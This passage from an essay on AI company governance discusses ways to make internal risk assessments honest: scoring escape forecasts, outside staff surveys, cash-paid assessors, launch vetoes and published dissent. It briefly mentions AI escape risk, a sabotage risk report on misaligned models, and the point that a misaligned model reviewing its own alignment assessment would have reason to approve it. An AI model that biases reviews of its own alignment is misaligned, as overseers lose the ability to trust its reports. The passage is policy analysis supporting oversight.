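Scoring forecasts can also penalize useful warnings. If an employee forecasts a 40% chance of an escape, her managers may tighten the controls and prevent it. Her Brier score is then 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 of a colleague who said 5%. Companies could reduce this problem by sealing forecasts until the results are in, and by asking mainly about tests whose design is already fixed.

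### Repeated staff surveys run by outsiders

An outside body could ask all employees the same questions every six months, keep individual replies from the company and publish the totals. Nobody has done this at a frontier AI company. Boeing's 2016 survey suggests this would be worth trying, since it recorded complaints of undue pressure before the first 737 MAX crash. But Boeing ran that survey itself, and the public learned the results only after the second crash.

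At Anthropic, a ten-minute questionnaire for all 5,300 employees would take about 880 hours of staff time each round. The company's lawyers would probably worry more about publication, because a result such as "30% of safety staff think the last launch was premature" could be used in a lawsuit. So the company would have to commit to publishing before it saw the answers.

Surveys are good at detecting pressure and distrust but worse at measuring technical risk. METR doubts that employees can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19%. A survey could also fail if managers ignore it, because employees who see no response to the first round are less likely to answer the second.

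### Assessors who can afford to say no

A company could pay its risk assessors entirely in cash, or in a fund that holds shares across the whole economy, so that a delayed launch wouldn't reduce their wealth. This would weaken the motive for wishful thinking that owning the company's shares creates. No study has tested this arrangement at an AI company. There is indirect evidence from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly once the factories they audited no longer controlled their fees, but that reform also included random checks.

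Paying risk assessors in cash instead of shares would be expensive at a company whose shares have made most of its staff millionaires. Good researchers would want a lot of cash to give up the shares, and those who accepted might be unusually worried about AI, which would bias the assessments toward overstating risk. Even without shares, an assessor who hopes to join a product team next year needs its managers to like her. The assessors' budget would also have to be independent of the projects they assess, unlike the budgets of NASA's local safety offices.

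### Power to stop a launch

Honest assessors achieve little if managers can launch anyway. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests, which shows that a company can stop a launch, but not whether it would let one person do so against the chief executive's wishes. Anthropic's policy used to commit it to pausing, and its critics object that it no longer does. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable when tests are unreliable, but it also makes it easier for managers to talk themselves out of a delay.

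False alarms make a veto more expensive for the company than most people would guess. Suppose one new model in 50 is dangerous, and an assessor's tests catch 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, she would stop 1.6 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, or about six needless delays for every justified one. She could do her job very well and still look obstructive to everyone waiting for a release. If a wrongly delayed launch costs $100 million, the company pays about $600 million in needless delays for each dangerous model she stops, which is cheap if that model could have caused a catastrophe.

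The most likely failure is that the person with the veto never uses it, or that managers waive it, as NASA's booster manager did before Challenger. Waiving it would be harder if only someone outside the project could grant a waiver and each waiver were published. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose most of the company's directors, may request an outside review of the August risk report but hadn't used that power when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

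### Published dissent

A company can also publish its own staff's objections alongside its conclusion. The nearest example in AI is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which rated the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe as very low. Four named employees wrote the main report, and Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by Evan Hubinger and a colleague and the other by METR. Named reviewers have their reputations at stake, and readers can later compare the reviews with what happened.

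Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer may catch errors and has no shares to protect. But Claude can't independently check whether Claude models are misaligned, because a misaligned model would have more reason than any other reviewer to approve the assessment.

Publishing dissent from a company's risk assessment takes time because someone has to remove trade secrets and dangerous details first. Rivals and lawyers will also quote what is published. The practice is most likely to fail if the company picks agreeable reviewers, or if reviewers soften their objections because their names will be on them. A company could let any employee who worked on an assessment add a short objection, signed or anonymous, and have an outside body decide what to redact. It could also publish how many of those employees disagreed with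 the final rating, which would reveal no technical secrets.
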